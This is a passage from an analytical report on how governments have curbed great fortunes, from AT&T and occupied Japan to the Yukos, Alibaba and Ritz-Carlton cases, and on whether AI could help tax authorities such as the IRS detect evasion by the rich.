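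AT&T, which ran about 97% of the US telephone business in the late 1920s, survived the New Deal. The Justice Department sued it in 1974 and settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 the company gave up its local networks to seven regional companies. The case is useful because no war or depression prompted the breakup. But AT&T had about three million shareholders, who received shares in the new companies, so the government reduced a firm's market power without having to confront a great private fortune.

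### Japan in war and under occupation

Japan had one of the most unequal income distributions in the industrial world before 1938, and its rich lost more than those of any other country described here. Moriguchi and Saez reconstructed the change from tax records that go back to 1886.

| Share of total personal income in Japan | 1938 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 20% | 6.4% |
| Richest 0.1% | 9.2% | 1.9% |
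| Richest 0.01% | 3.8% | 0.6% |

The fall happened almost entirely within the top 1%. The war had little effect on the income share of the next 4%.

Japan's military government started the fall in top incomes shown in the table with a general mobilisation law in 1938. It wanted to win a war and answered to no voters. It capped dividends, executive bonuses and rents, steered money into war bonds and raised taxes six times between 1937 and 1945. Inflation destroyed much of the value of bonds and deposits. American bombing did enormous damage, but only in 1945, when top incomes had already been falling for years. Accounts of this period often credit the American occupation, which began only after the fall in the table.

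The occupation authorities then went after wealth itself, in three ways.

- **The capital levy** was a steep tax on property, collected from 1946 to 1951. In its first year it reached about 13% of households and took a third of their property on average. The richest 5,000 households lost more than 70%.
- **The land reform** of 1947–50 made landlords sell their farmland to their tenants. Prices had risen by 5,300% in four years, so the fixed compensation was worth only a fraction of the land. Tenants had farmed 46% of cultivated land in 1941, and by 1955 they farmed 9%.
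- Officials also broke up the **zaibatsu**, the family-owned conglomerates that dominated Japanese industry. They expelled the directors, confiscated their shares and distributed them to employees and other investors at a market price.

These measures hardly changed top incomes, which had already collapsed, but they did change who owned what. Between 1936 and 1949, the largest estates (the top 0.01%) shrank by a factor of 140, while estates in the lower half of the top 1% shrank by a factor of 18. Moriguchi and Saez argue that the occupation's main achievement was to make the wartime levelling last. The old families could not rebuild their fortunes because their assets were gone and top income tax rates stayed at 60–75% until the late 1980s. The economy did not obviously suffer, since average real incomes rose sixfold between 1955 and 1973.

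The occupiers had advantages that an elected government lacks. They commanded an army in a defeated country, and they associated the zaibatsu families with the wartime regime. They also did not need the owners' money or votes, so the owners had nobody to lobby. Roosevelt, by contrast, needed a scandal over forged telegrams to get a weakened version of his bill through Congress.

### How much of it lasted

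Mergers have undone much of what the break-ups of Standard Oil and AT&T achieved. ExxonMobil combines the two largest pieces of Standard Oil. One of the seven regional companies split off from AT&T bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

Taxes on the rich have also fallen far. The top US rates are now 37% on income and 40% on estates. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, another review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, says supporters of progressive tax were put on the defensive as memories of the wars faded. By 2005, the share of US income going to the richest 0.1% had tripled from its low point and returned to its level before the Second World War.

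The corporate structure left by the New Deal has outlasted some of its laws. Congress ended the separation of commercial and investment banking in 1999. According to Encyclopedia.pub, SEC staff recommended repealing the utility law in 1995 because they thought it had achieved its purpose and now held the industry back, and Congress repealed it in 2005. Yet large pyramids had not returned to the United States when Kandel and colleagues wrote in 2013.

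In Japan, the richest 1%'s share of income rose from 7.3% in 1995 to 9.2% in 2005, the highest since the war but less than half the 1938 share. The very largest estates were smaller in real terms in 2005 than in 1936, although income per head had grown tenfold. After the occupation, big companies regrouped in networks called keiretsu, whose members owned one another's shares, but the founding families did not regain control.

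Legislatures can cut a tax rate quickly, as American ones did repeatedly, but taking land back from millions of farmers who now own it and vote is much harder. This is a reason to expect broad ownership to last longer than high taxes do, although in Japan high taxes also helped sustain broad ownership for forty years.

### Was mass war necessary?

Other evidence supports Scheve and Stasavage on the importance of mass armies. The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez found that wars in which more than 2% of the population served led to substantial increases in top income tax rates, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). Like them, she credits war rather than democracy. Moriguchi and Saez note that the Second World War had a much smaller effect on top incomes in neutral Sweden and Switzerland than in the countries that fought.

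But conscription cannot explain every increase. The US was at peace and in a depression when it raised its top income tax rate from 25% to 63% in 1932 and to 79% in 1936. The Japanese case also shows that a wartime state may tax the rich because it needs the money, whether or not its citizens think the burden is fair.

In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) find that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it, a condition that is important for automation. Their data cover up to 18 countries. They argue that war causes class conflict. The poor want the rich to pay in exchange for conscription, while the rich want lower taxes because they expect the war to destroy some of their wealth.

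If Scheve and Stasavage are right, the appeals to equal sacrifice that once produced steep taxes no longer persuade people in a country that fights with drones and a small professional force. Canadians for Tax Fairness, which campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, reports this conclusion in a summary of their book. A libertarian reviewer at FEE welcomes it and expects that such taxes "won't be coming back".

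In their theory, voters may support taxing the rich whenever they believe that the state has favoured the rich unfairly. War is the most powerful example, but automation could supply a new grievance if governments gave AI companies cheap land, electricity and contracts while other people lost their jobs. The bank rescues of 2008 gave American voters a grievance of this kind, but the top income tax rate rose only from 35% to 39.6%. Dorr and Shin's result is also discouraging, because owners who collect most of the income from an automated economy would have far more resources to resist higher taxes.

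### Does only violence level wealth?

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that, since the Stone Age, large reductions in inequality have nearly always followed one of four kinds of catastrophe: wars of mass mobilisation, revolutions that transform society, the collapse of states, and plagues that kill much of the population. Peaceful reform, democracy and economic growth have done much less on their own. Plagues reduced income inequality by making workers scarce, which let survivors demand higher wages.

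Japan looks like one of his best examples, because the richest 1% lost two thirds of their share of income in seven years of war, after half a century in which their share had recovered from every fall. But the war explains that fall better than it explains what happened afterward. Japan, France and the United States all went through the Second World War, and the richest 0.1% in each had about the same share of income in the 1960s. Since then the American share has soared, while the Japanese and French shares have stayed fairly low. Peacetime policy and institutions must explain that difference. Moriguchi and Saez point in particular to Japanese unions and the practice of promoting managers from within.

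The economist Daniel Waldenström objects more directly in *Richer and More Equal* (2024). He argues that wealth became more equal in the 20th-century West mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions, and much less because war and taxes destroyed large fortunes. On this view, peaceful levelling has already happened on a large scale.

Automation would make levelling wealth harder on either account. Most people bought their homes and built their pensions out of wages, so if wages shrink, fewer people could build wealth in the way Waldenström describes. If Scheidel is right, governments had little chance of levelling wealth peacefully in the first place, and automation would also stop some of the catastrophes he describes from levelling it. A plague cannot raise wages when employers don't need workers. A war between automated armies could still wreck factories and wipe out savings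 through inflation, and the government would still need revenue, but it would have no returning soldiers to repay.

The American break-ups are a partial exception to Scheidel's rule. The Depression was a severe shock but not a violent one, and the government began to act against the utility pyramids four years before war broke out in Europe. The exception is only partial because the break-ups mostly reduced the power of the rich over companies and markets, while Scheidel writes about the distribution of income and wealth. A government mainly worried about who controls the economy may be able to achieve more peacefully than one that hopes to equalise fortunes.

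### Payrolls and tax records

Another explanation emphasizes what governments could collect more than what citizens demanded. Tax officials can easily miss income when they rely on taxpayers to report it themselves. They miss less when employers deduct the tax before paying wages (withholding), or when employers and banks send them their own records of what they paid (third-party reporting).

The United States adopted wage withholding in 1943. The number of Americans paying income tax grew from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945. Japan introduced an extensive withholding system in 1949. Moriguchi and Saez cite an estimate that the Japanese tax office captured nearly 100% of employment income, from which employers withheld tax, but only about 50% of business income and 10% of farm income, which people declared themselves.

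The economists Henrik Kleven, Claus Thustrup Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez have a theory of why employers report honestly even when both they and their workers would gain from lying. A company with hundreds of employees needs accurate accounts to function, and any of the many people who see them could expose a false report, out of anger or for a reward. A small family business can keep a secret much more easily.

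This account explains how governments learned to tax almost everybody. It explains less well why they taxed the rich, and the dates do not always fit. The incomes of Japan's richest 1% had collapsed before the 1949 system existed. In the United States, withholding has continued since 1943, yet the richest have regained their old share of income. The American government had the capacity throughout but stopped wanting to use it to limit their share.

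Large-scale automation would weaken the system by reducing wages, the income that tax authorities can track best. It could also remove the employees who keep large companies honest. A trillion-dollar firm with a dozen human employees would be able to keep secrets as well as a family shop, unless its AI systems had to report to the tax office. Tax authorities can also track some income from capital. Japanese companies and banks deduct tax from dividends and interest before paying them out, and evasion of those taxes is thought to be low. But withholding works only when money changes hands, and an owner whose shares rise in value receives no payment for the gain without selling them.

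## When has curbing the rich strengthened rulers instead?

Unaccountable governments can subdue the rich much faster than democracies do. American officials needed seventeen years to break up the utility pyramids, while Russia's government took the main part of the country's largest oil company within fourteen months of arresting its chief executive. Russia, China and Saudi Arabia have all had the capacity and the will to act against great fortunes in this century, but their rulers were not accountable to anyone. Each government gave a public reason for its campaign that was at least partly true.

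### Russia and Yukos

In 1995 Boris Yeltsin's government was short of money, and many people expected the Communists to win the next presidential election. The government borrowed about $800 million from a few businessmen and gave them shares in 12 state companies as security. When it failed to repay, the lenders sold the shares in rigged auctions, usually to themselves, as Treisman recounts in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010). The sales came only after the 1996 election, so the lenders had good reason to help Yeltsin win. Mikhail Khodorkovsky got 45% of the oil company Yukos for about $160 million, a little over half the stake's market value at the time.

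Critics accused these new owners, the "oligarchs", of capturing the state. Guriev and Rachinsky write in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* that others saw them as the only counterweight to a corrupt bureaucracy. Treisman reports that oil output at the companies sold to oligarchs rose by 62% between 1999 and 2003, compared with 15% at state-owned companies.

Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and reportedly offered to let the oligarchs keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Khodorkovsky backed opposition parties anyway, and armed officers arrested him in October 2003. The tax ministry accused Yukos of evading tax through sham companies in low-tax regions. It demanded about €15 billion for 2000 to 2003, including interest and penalties.

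Yukos did get court hearings, but its lawyers had only four days to study a file of at least 43,000 pages. Bailiffs gave the company five days to pay the first bill and soon seized its main production subsidiary, Yuganskneftegaz. A Moscow court cancelled the seizure, but an appeal court restored it twelve days later, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia*. In December 2004 the state auctioned 76.79% of the subsidiary. The only bidder, Baikalfinansgrup, paid $9.4 billion, and state-owned Rosneft bought that company within days.

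The price was low but not absurd. A bank working for the bailiffs had valued the whole subsidiary at $15.7–18.3 billion, so the auctioned stake was worth $12–14 billion. Subtracting the $2.9 billion of tax claims against the subsidiary lowers this to about $10–12 billion, although the seller was also the one making those claims.

International judges disagreed about Russia's motive. In 2011 the European Court found that Yukos had evaded tax and had not shown that the state singled it out. The court saw too little evidence that Russia had misused the proceedings to destroy the company, according to its press release, *European Court finds Russia did not misuse legal proceedings to destroy YUKOS* (2011). But it also found that the trial was unfair, some penalties were retroactive and the enforcement was disproportionate. It later ordered Russia to pay former shareholders about €1.9 billion,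 as McCarthy (2014) describes in *OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia*.

Three arbitrators in The Hague went further, holding unanimously that Russia had in effect expropriated Yukos, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Awards Issued in 3 Arbitrations Between Former Shareholders of Yukos* (2014). Mondaq quotes their finding that Russia's main aim was "not to collect taxes but rather to bankrupt Yukos and appropriate its assets". IISD's *Yukos v. Russia* explains that the arbitrators cut the damages by a quarter because of Yukos's own tax abuses but still awarded $50 billion.

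The European case concerned the tax and enforcement proceedings, while the arbitrators also considered the harassment of Yukos's executives and lawyers. The court's and the arbitrators' findings about the tax itself are compatible, since a government can punish real tax evasion to remove a rival. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal in October 2025 (Associated Press, *Dutch Supreme Court rejects Russia's final appeal in $50B Yukos case*, 2025). Russia now owes over $65 billion with interest, but the shareholders are unlikely to recover most of it, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025).

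Taking Yukos did not make Russia more equal. *From Soviets to oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2018) estimates that the richest tenth's share of income rose from 20–25% in Soviet times to 45–50% in the 1990s and has stayed there. It also estimates that rich Russians hold as much financial wealth abroad as the whole population holds at home. Money had been leaving since the early 1990s, so the Yukos affair cannot explain all of this offshore wealth.

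The effect on investment is harder to judge. In 2003 Yukos was investing more in oil production than any other Russian company. Growth in Russia's oil output then slowed from about 9% in 2004 to under 3% in 2005. Yet Logvinenko (2018) notes that foreign money kept coming, because from 2006 the government made it far easier for foreigners to buy minority stakes in state companies. Those stakes gave them a share of the profits without control.

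Putin became harder to remove because he had jailed or exiled the oligarchs most willing to fund his opponents, and the others had seen what happened to them. High oil prices also helped him. In 2020 he changed the constitution so he could stay in office until 2036.

### China's technology crackdown

Jack Ma founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company. In October 2020 he gave a speech accusing China's banks of thinking like pawnshops and its regulators of stifling innovation. Ant was about to raise about $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had personally made the decision.

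The regulators had a serious argument, because Ant had arranged about 2.1 trillion yuan of loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books. Banks would bear nearly all the losses if borrowers stopped paying. Draft rules published the day before the suspension would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of such loans. The rules covered the whole industry, but critics took their timing as a sign that Ma's speech had provoked them.

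The case against Alibaba followed a more regular procedure. In April 2021 the market regulator fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. The fine was 4% of its domestic sales in 2019, within the 1–10% that China's competition law allows. Six months later the regulator fined the delivery company Meituan for the same practice. Alibaba accepted its fine without going to court, where it would have had little chance of winning. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, and in 2017 the country's chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence as a false Western ideal.

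In August 2021 Xi called for "common prosperity", including limits on excessive incomes and more giving by rich people and companies. Alibaba and Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, each promised 100 billion yuan for social projects. They did so under pressure, and no tax law set the amounts. The government never adopted the general taxes that would have redistributed more. The legislature authorised trials of a property tax in October 2021, but the finance ministry shelved plans to expand them five months later. China still had no inheritance tax. The official Gini coefficient for income barely changed, from 0.468 in 2020 to 0.465 in 2023.

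Control of the companies changed more than the distribution of income did. State bodies bought 1% "golden shares" in subsidiaries of Alibaba and of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which gave them far more influence than the size of the stakes would suggest. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from over 50% to about 6%.

Alibaba's share price fell by about 80% in the two years after the speech. Private investment in China fell by 0.4% in 2023, while total investment grew by 3%. The property slump explains much of the drop in private investment, since private investment outside property rose by 9.2%.

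As growth weakened, the government became friendlier to private business. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma and other founders to a televised meeting, and a law to protect and promote private companies took effect that May. The law includes some general promises to owners, but enforcement depends on courts that the party controls.

The crackdown silenced one of the few people in China with enough money and fame to criticise Xi's policies in public. But it cannot explain how Xi became so hard to remove, because he had already abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and led a state that watches its citizens closely with AI.

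### The Ritz-Carlton detentions

On 4 November 2017 King Salman of Saudi Arabia created an anti-corruption committee by decree and put his son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, in charge. Security forces at once began detaining princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. *A Statement by the Royal Court* (2019), the official account from the Royal Embassy of Saudi Arabia, reports that the committee summoned 381 people, some only as witnesses. Of these, 87 confessed and settled, 8 refused to settle, and the public prosecutor would not settle with another 56 because they faced other criminal charges. The statement also reports that the treasury recovered more than 400 billion riyals ($107 billion) in property, companies, cash and other assets.

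At least some of the suspicions were reasonable. One man who settled, Prince Turki bin Nasser, had taken part in an arms deal that led to corruption investigations in Britain and the United States, according to Fortune (2018). But the detainees were negotiating for their freedom, so their confessions prove little. Some of those who did not settle spent 16 months in detention without charge or trial, and Human Rights Watch (2019) called the campaign "completely outside the rule of law". The New York Times found that 17 detainees needed hospital treatment for physical abuse and that one later died in custody, according to another Human Rights Watch report. Saudi officials denied mistreating anyone.

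Nobody outside the government can verify the 400 billion riyal figure. The finance minister said settlements had brought in just over 50 billion by December 2018, as Kalin, Rashad and Khalid (2018) reported. He expected nearly as much cash in 2019, according to The Jerusalem Post. The rest may be land and company shares, including about a third of the construction giant Saudi Binladin Group, but the government published no list of the assets.

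Accounts also differ on who received the assets. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2024) reports that some companies went to the Public Investment Fund, a state fund of nearly $1 trillion that the crown prince controls. One of them owned the planes that Saudi agents used in the 2018 murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. According to Middle East Eye, the fund's governor ordered the transfer of 20 companies. But the finance minister said that the fund had no role in the ministry-owned company that manages the seized assets. Both accounts could be true if some companies went directly to the fund.

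Critics dismissed the campaign as a power play (Kalin, 2019, *Saudi Arabia ends $100bn 'corruption drive' dismissed by critics as power play*). The choice of detainees supports this view. One was Prince Miteb bin Abdullah, a son of the previous king. King Salman had just dismissed him as head of the National Guard, the last major armed force outside the crown prince's control. Saudi Arabia has no national elections, so senior princes were almost the only people who could have stopped the crown prince from taking the throne.

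There is little sign that ordinary Saudis gained. The government does not publish basic poverty data, but a United Nations body estimates that about one in seven Saudi nationals lives in poverty. Foreign direct investment fell from $7.5 billion in 2016 to $1.4 billion in 2017, but most of 2017 had passed before the arrests. In 2018, investment was still well below its 2016 level.

### Telling a public check from a seizure

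The Yukos arbitrators judged the takeover by whether it served the public interest, avoided discrimination, followed due process and compensated the owners. These standards protect investors, and they suit a forced sale better than a tax, since no government compensates people for paying tax. Citizens can ask four questions to tell whether their government is checking economic power or taking it for itself.

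| | Yukos | Ant and Alibaba | Ritz-Carlton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did general rules decide who had to pay? | Partly: the tax evasion was real, but some penalties were retroactive | Partly: the rules covered whole industries, but the timing pointed to Ma | No: a committee chose whom to summon |
| Could an independent court stop the state? | No: higher courts quickly reversed rulings that favoured Yukos | No: the courts answer to the party | No: most cases ended in private settlements |
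| Where did the money or control go? | To the treasury and state oil companies | To the treasury, company-run social projects and state shareholders | To the treasury and, reportedly, the crown prince's fund |
| Could citizens still remove the rulers? | Less and less | No | No |

Prosecuting rich people can strengthen a ruler even when they are guilty. If many rich people have broken some law, a ruler who chooses which of them to prosecute has power over all of them. AI that detects tax evasion could increase this power by giving the government evidence against far more people. Requiring the government to pursue every large case, or explain to a court why it has not, would limit its choice.

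Money going to the treasury or a fall in inequality doesn't prove much either. A ruler who controls the budget alone can spend public money on staying in power, and Japan's wartime government brought down top incomes without answering to voters. The last question in the table matters most over time, because rulers nobody can remove can eventually rewrite the rules and replace the judges.

Another clue is what happens to owners who obey. In a working tax system, owners who pay what they owe remain free to criticise the government. The Yukos arbitrators concluded that Russia would have bankrupted the company even if it had paid its taxes. Ma recovered some official favour, but only after giving up control of Ant and largely disappearing from public life.

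Democracies also choose whom to target. American prosecutors chose Standard Oil partly because Rockefeller had powerful enemies, and the occupation of Japan singled out particular zaibatsu families. In 2022 the British government froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen whom no court had convicted of anything, mainly because of his links to the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich. The UK Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2025, with one judge dissenting. But Shvidler could argue his case before judges whom ministers could not dismiss. Voters had also replaced the government that sanctioned him, although its successor defended the decision.

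Ukraine passed a law against oligarchs in 2021 that risked strengthening the president. It lets a security council, which the president chairs, put people on a public register if they meet three of four criteria, such as great wealth or influence over the media. Those on the register may not finance political parties or bid in large privatisations. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers that advises European governments, warned in 2023 that the law could become a weapon against political opponents. It advised Ukraine to strengthen its general rules on competition, media ownership and party finance instead of applying the law.

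## Could AI help tax authorities collect what the rich owe?

A government can check private wealth without passing a new law by collecting the taxes people already owe. Americans leave an estimated $696 billion of federal tax unpaid every year, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, already uses AI to help decide whom to audit. Better choices help only if the IRS has enough staff to carry out the audits and collect the money, and even then audits can recover only what the rich legally owe.

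### Why evasion at the top is hard to find

The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much tax people evade. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) pooled 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. In most income groups, auditors found that people had left 4–5% of their true income off their returns. In the richest 0.01%, they found only 0.6%. If the audits caught all evasion, the very rich would underreport a smaller share of their income than any other group.

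Other IRS records show that the top 0.01% evaded more tax than random audits had implied. Each year, the IRS also audited about 17% of this group because it had reason to suspect them. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, these audits showed that the group had evaded at least 1.2% of its taxes, compared with less than 0.05% in the random audits.

Offshore accounts explain part of the difference. From 2008 the US government took legal action against foreign banks and offered not to prosecute their American customers who confessed to having undeclared accounts. Auditors had earlier checked 98 of these people for such accounts in random audits, and had caught fewer than five. In a related group, who declared $124 billion in tax havens for the first time, the top 0.01% of earners owned 21% of the money, compared with about 7% of wealth that was not hidden.

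Private businesses probably hide even more. Partnerships and S corporations, a common type of American private company, pay no corporate income tax. They pass their profits to their owners, who report them on their own returns. The richest 0.01% receive up to half of their taxable income this way. A partnership can own part of another partnership, which also belongs partly to a trust. An auditor who starts with the owner's return sees only the final figure, not whether a business three layers down exaggerated its expenses. In the random audits, auditors rarely checked the businesses' own books. When the IRS audited a sample of 4,515 S corporations, it found they had left out almost 20% of their true income. By 2019 it was auditing only about one in 2,000 partnerships and S corporations.

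Valuation is a different problem, because the tax may depend on a price that no market has set. Guyton and colleagues mention the syndicated conservation easement, a scheme popular with high earners. Suppose investors form a partnership that buys land for $5 million and promises never to develop it. An appraiser says the land would have been worth $50 million to a developer, and the investors deduct most of that value as a charitable gift. Every document may be genuine, so the IRS has to show that the appraisal is wrong.

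Guyton and colleagues attribute the pattern to the cost of hiding income. A chain of shell companies that costs $100,000 a year to run would be worthwhile for someone who wants to evade $5 million in tax, but not for someone who wants to evade $20,000. When they add estimates of offshore and business evasion, the richest 1% account for between 20% and 44% of all unreported income, compared with 11% in the random audits. The range is wide because little is known about hidden income. Their figures include honest mistakes and some arrangements that taxpayers would defend as legal.

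### Getting the data from banks

A tax authority does not have to detect income that a bank has already reported to it. A 2010 US law requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans, and the reporting began in 2014. Banks that refuse lose 30% of certain payments from the United States.

More than 100 other countries and territories now exchange bank data under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published in 2014. Each bank identifies where its customers are tax residents and reports their balances and investment income to its own country's tax authority once a year. That authority passes the data to the customer's home country, which can check it against the customer's tax return.

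The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households keep as much wealth offshore as they did before countries began exchanging data on financial accounts, about 10% of world GDP. But only about a quarter of it now escapes tax, whereas most of it did before. If that is right, the biggest recent success against hidden wealth came from a reporting rule and owed little to AI. AI could make the data more useful by matching foreign records to the right taxpayers and tracing accounts through shell companies, but it cannot supply data that nobody reports. The exchange does not cover houses or art, and the United States has not joined the common standard, although it receives data under its own law.

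### From a risk score to a payment

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described in March 2026 how the IRS uses AI to select cases. The later stages of an audit appear in Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*. Put together, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The tax authority collects tax returns, reports from employers and banks, and the results of past audits.
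2. Analysts train a model on the past audits to predict which returns are likely to be wrong, and the model gives each new return a risk score.
3. An official looks at the high-scoring returns and decides which ones to audit.
4. An examiner meets the taxpayer and checks receipts, bank records and sometimes returns from other years.
5. A taxpayer who disputes the result can go to the IRS's appeals office and then to tax court.
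6. If the taxpayer still does not pay, collection staff send letters, telephone and eventually assign an officer to the case.

So far, machine learning has mostly improved the risk score. According to *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025), the IRS uses it to find suspicious returns from high earners, large partnerships and hedge funds. But a model can learn only from the returns the IRS audits and the evasion its auditors find. A model trained on random audits like those Guyton and colleagues studied would wrongly predict that the very rich hardly ever cheat. To get good predictions about complicated businesses, the IRS would first need specialists to audit more of them thoroughly.

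### What happened when tax authorities tried it

The most encouraging numbers come from Italy. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues studied about 19 million tax returns from sole proprietors and 257,701 audits. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how much evasion an audit would detect. They then asked what would have happened if the tax authority had dropped the least promising 10% of its audits and used the time on more promising ones.

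Nobody knows what an audit of an unaudited return would have found. Battaglini and colleagues could work around this because Italian law gives the tax authority five years to audit a return. The authority audited some returns that it had passed over in an earlier year, so their results are known. Replacing the worst 10% of audits with the most promising of these would have raised detected evasion by as much as 39%, compared with 6.5% for replacing them with average audits.

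Tax authorities do not collect all the evasion they detect. About 7% of the audited Italians appealed, and another 37% neither appealed nor paid on time. If we count only cases in which people paid in full and on time, the gain from better selection was 29%. These results are also simulated, and they cover small businesses, whose finances are much simpler than a billionaire's. The model caps the largest 1% of cases so that a few extreme ones do not distort its predictions. This is sensible for small businesses, but a few extreme cases may account for most of the money among the very rich.

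A field trial in India shows how the later steps can fail, and Bullock and colleagues describe its poor follow-up. ICTD's *improving state taxation capacity using administrative data* explains that bogus firms in India exist only on paper and sell fake receipts, which real firms use to cut their tax bills. In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) built a model to find bogus firms in one state and sent inspectors to some of the firms it flagged, leaving a random group uninspected for comparison. The model was accurate, but the inspections did not significantly increase the number of registrations cancelled or the tax recovered. Barwahwala and colleagues blame selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the tax department's existing systems.

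In Senegal, a formula was worse than tax inspectors at choosing whom to audit. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues describe a trial in which inspectors chose half of the country's annual audits and a simple risk-scoring formula chose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the formula's audits. In the World Bank version of the paper, those audits also detected 47% less evasion. Senegal had little digital data, and inspectors may have known things about local firms that the data did not include. The formula was also far cruder than current AI, so the trial is weak evidence about what a well-equipped tax authority could do now, though it is better evidence that staff may not follow a computer's choices.

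### Which audits pay

Boning and colleagues measured what the IRS earns from in-person audits of taxpayers at different income levels. They used internal accounts and time logs for returns from 2010 to 2014, and included overheads such as buildings and managers. Auditors' time on cases makes up only about 20% of the full cost.

| Income group | Average cost of an audit | Revenue per dollar spent | Revenue per dollar if audits expand |
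|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $0.96 | $1.31 |
| Top 1% | $11,382 | $4.25 | $5.82 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $6.29 | $8.62 |

The last column is higher because some costs, such as computer systems, would not grow with the number of audits. It is also based on the assumption that extra audits would find as much as existing ones. The evidence for this is that revenue per hour of auditing stayed about the same while audit rates fell by 40% over the period. If the IRS had been cutting its least useful audits, revenue per hour should have risen.

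An audit also makes people pay more in later years. Boning and colleagues followed randomly audited taxpayers for 14 years and found that this extra tax was worth about three times what the audit itself raised. With this effect included, an extra dollar spent on auditing people between the 90th and 99th percentiles brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half. They had too few cases to measure the later effect precisely within the top 1%. They also left out the IRS division that handles large businesses and international cases, so the returns from the most complicated audits remain uncertain. Audits of the top 0.1% in their data took an average of 65 hours, which is little time to analyze a chain of partnerships.

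Despite these returns, the IRS has spent a lot of effort on poor families. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues found that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and addresses. Most of the difference arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. In simulations of other ways to choose which claimants to audit, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants when it tried to avoid audits that find nothing or concentrated on wrongly claimed credits, but not when it looked for the largest amounts of unpaid tax.

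IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told Congress in May 2023 that the agency's early research supported the finding. That September he announced that the IRS would change how it selects returns for audit and greatly reduce the number of audits focused on such credits. The case shows that the goal officials give a model can matter as much as its accuracy. A tax authority could find errors in a very high share of its audits by choosing simple returns from poor people, and collect almost nothing from the rich. Officials could also use the same scores to target a government's political opponents.

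### The IRS in 2026

The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, compared with 10 in its first inventory in August 2022, according to GAO. The actual increase was smaller, because 43 projects that had begun before August 2022 entered the inventory only later. Seventy-seven of the 126 uses were still in development. Only 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. The rest included chatbots for taxpayers and tools that translate the agency's 60-year-old computer code into modern languages.

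The IRS lost nearly a third of its audit staff in government cutbacks, according to Money (2026). It opened 205,000 audits in fiscal 2025, down from 335,000 the year before and over a million in 2017. GAO reports that the cuts also hit the people who build the agency's AI. The research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and a separate technology team stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects. One official said that the IRS might never use a model for ranking audits because there might be nobody left to do the audits. Fewer audits also produce less data for training the next model. In February 2026 the IRS brought back expert reviews of high-impact AI, but the team that oversees its AI had lost over three quarters of its staff the year before.

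To see how staff and software combine, suppose a tax authority carries out 1,000 audits of rich people, finds unpaid tax in 20% of those audits, and collects $500,000 from each successful one.

| | Audits | Hit rate | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 20% | $100 million |
| AI doubles the hit rate | 1,000 | 40% | $200 million |
| AI doubles the hit rate, but a third of auditors leave | 667 | 40% | $133 million |
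| A third of auditors leave and AI does not help | 667 | 20% | $67 million |

With a third fewer auditors, the hit rate has to rise from 20% to 30% to keep revenue level. Doubling it is also optimistic, since the best Italian result, a 39% rise in detected evasion, would leave the smaller staff with about $93 million, less than before. AI could do more if it also made each audit faster, and IRS agents can already use it to draft audit reports and document requests, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*. However, the $133 million shrinks again if half of the people who owe money contest the bill or cannot pay.

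Audit revenue fell 35% in fiscal 2025, NPR reports, after rising 41% the year before, when the IRS had been hiring. The loss was $3.5 billion, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The number of new audits fell by 39%, about as much as revenue, so there is no sign that AI made up for the missing auditors. It may be too early to tell, since an audit can take years to bring in money and many of the AI tools were unfinished. Werfel, who now advises a company that sells AI tax preparation, told Money that he expects AI to become extremely powerful at finding evasion soon.

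### Taxpayers have AI too

The rich can use AI to look for ways to pay less tax. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested language models on 36 known American schemes for reducing tax. They called a scheme correct if it would survive in court, and viable if it had enough legal support for a taxpayer who disclosed it to avoid penalties, even if a court later rejected it.

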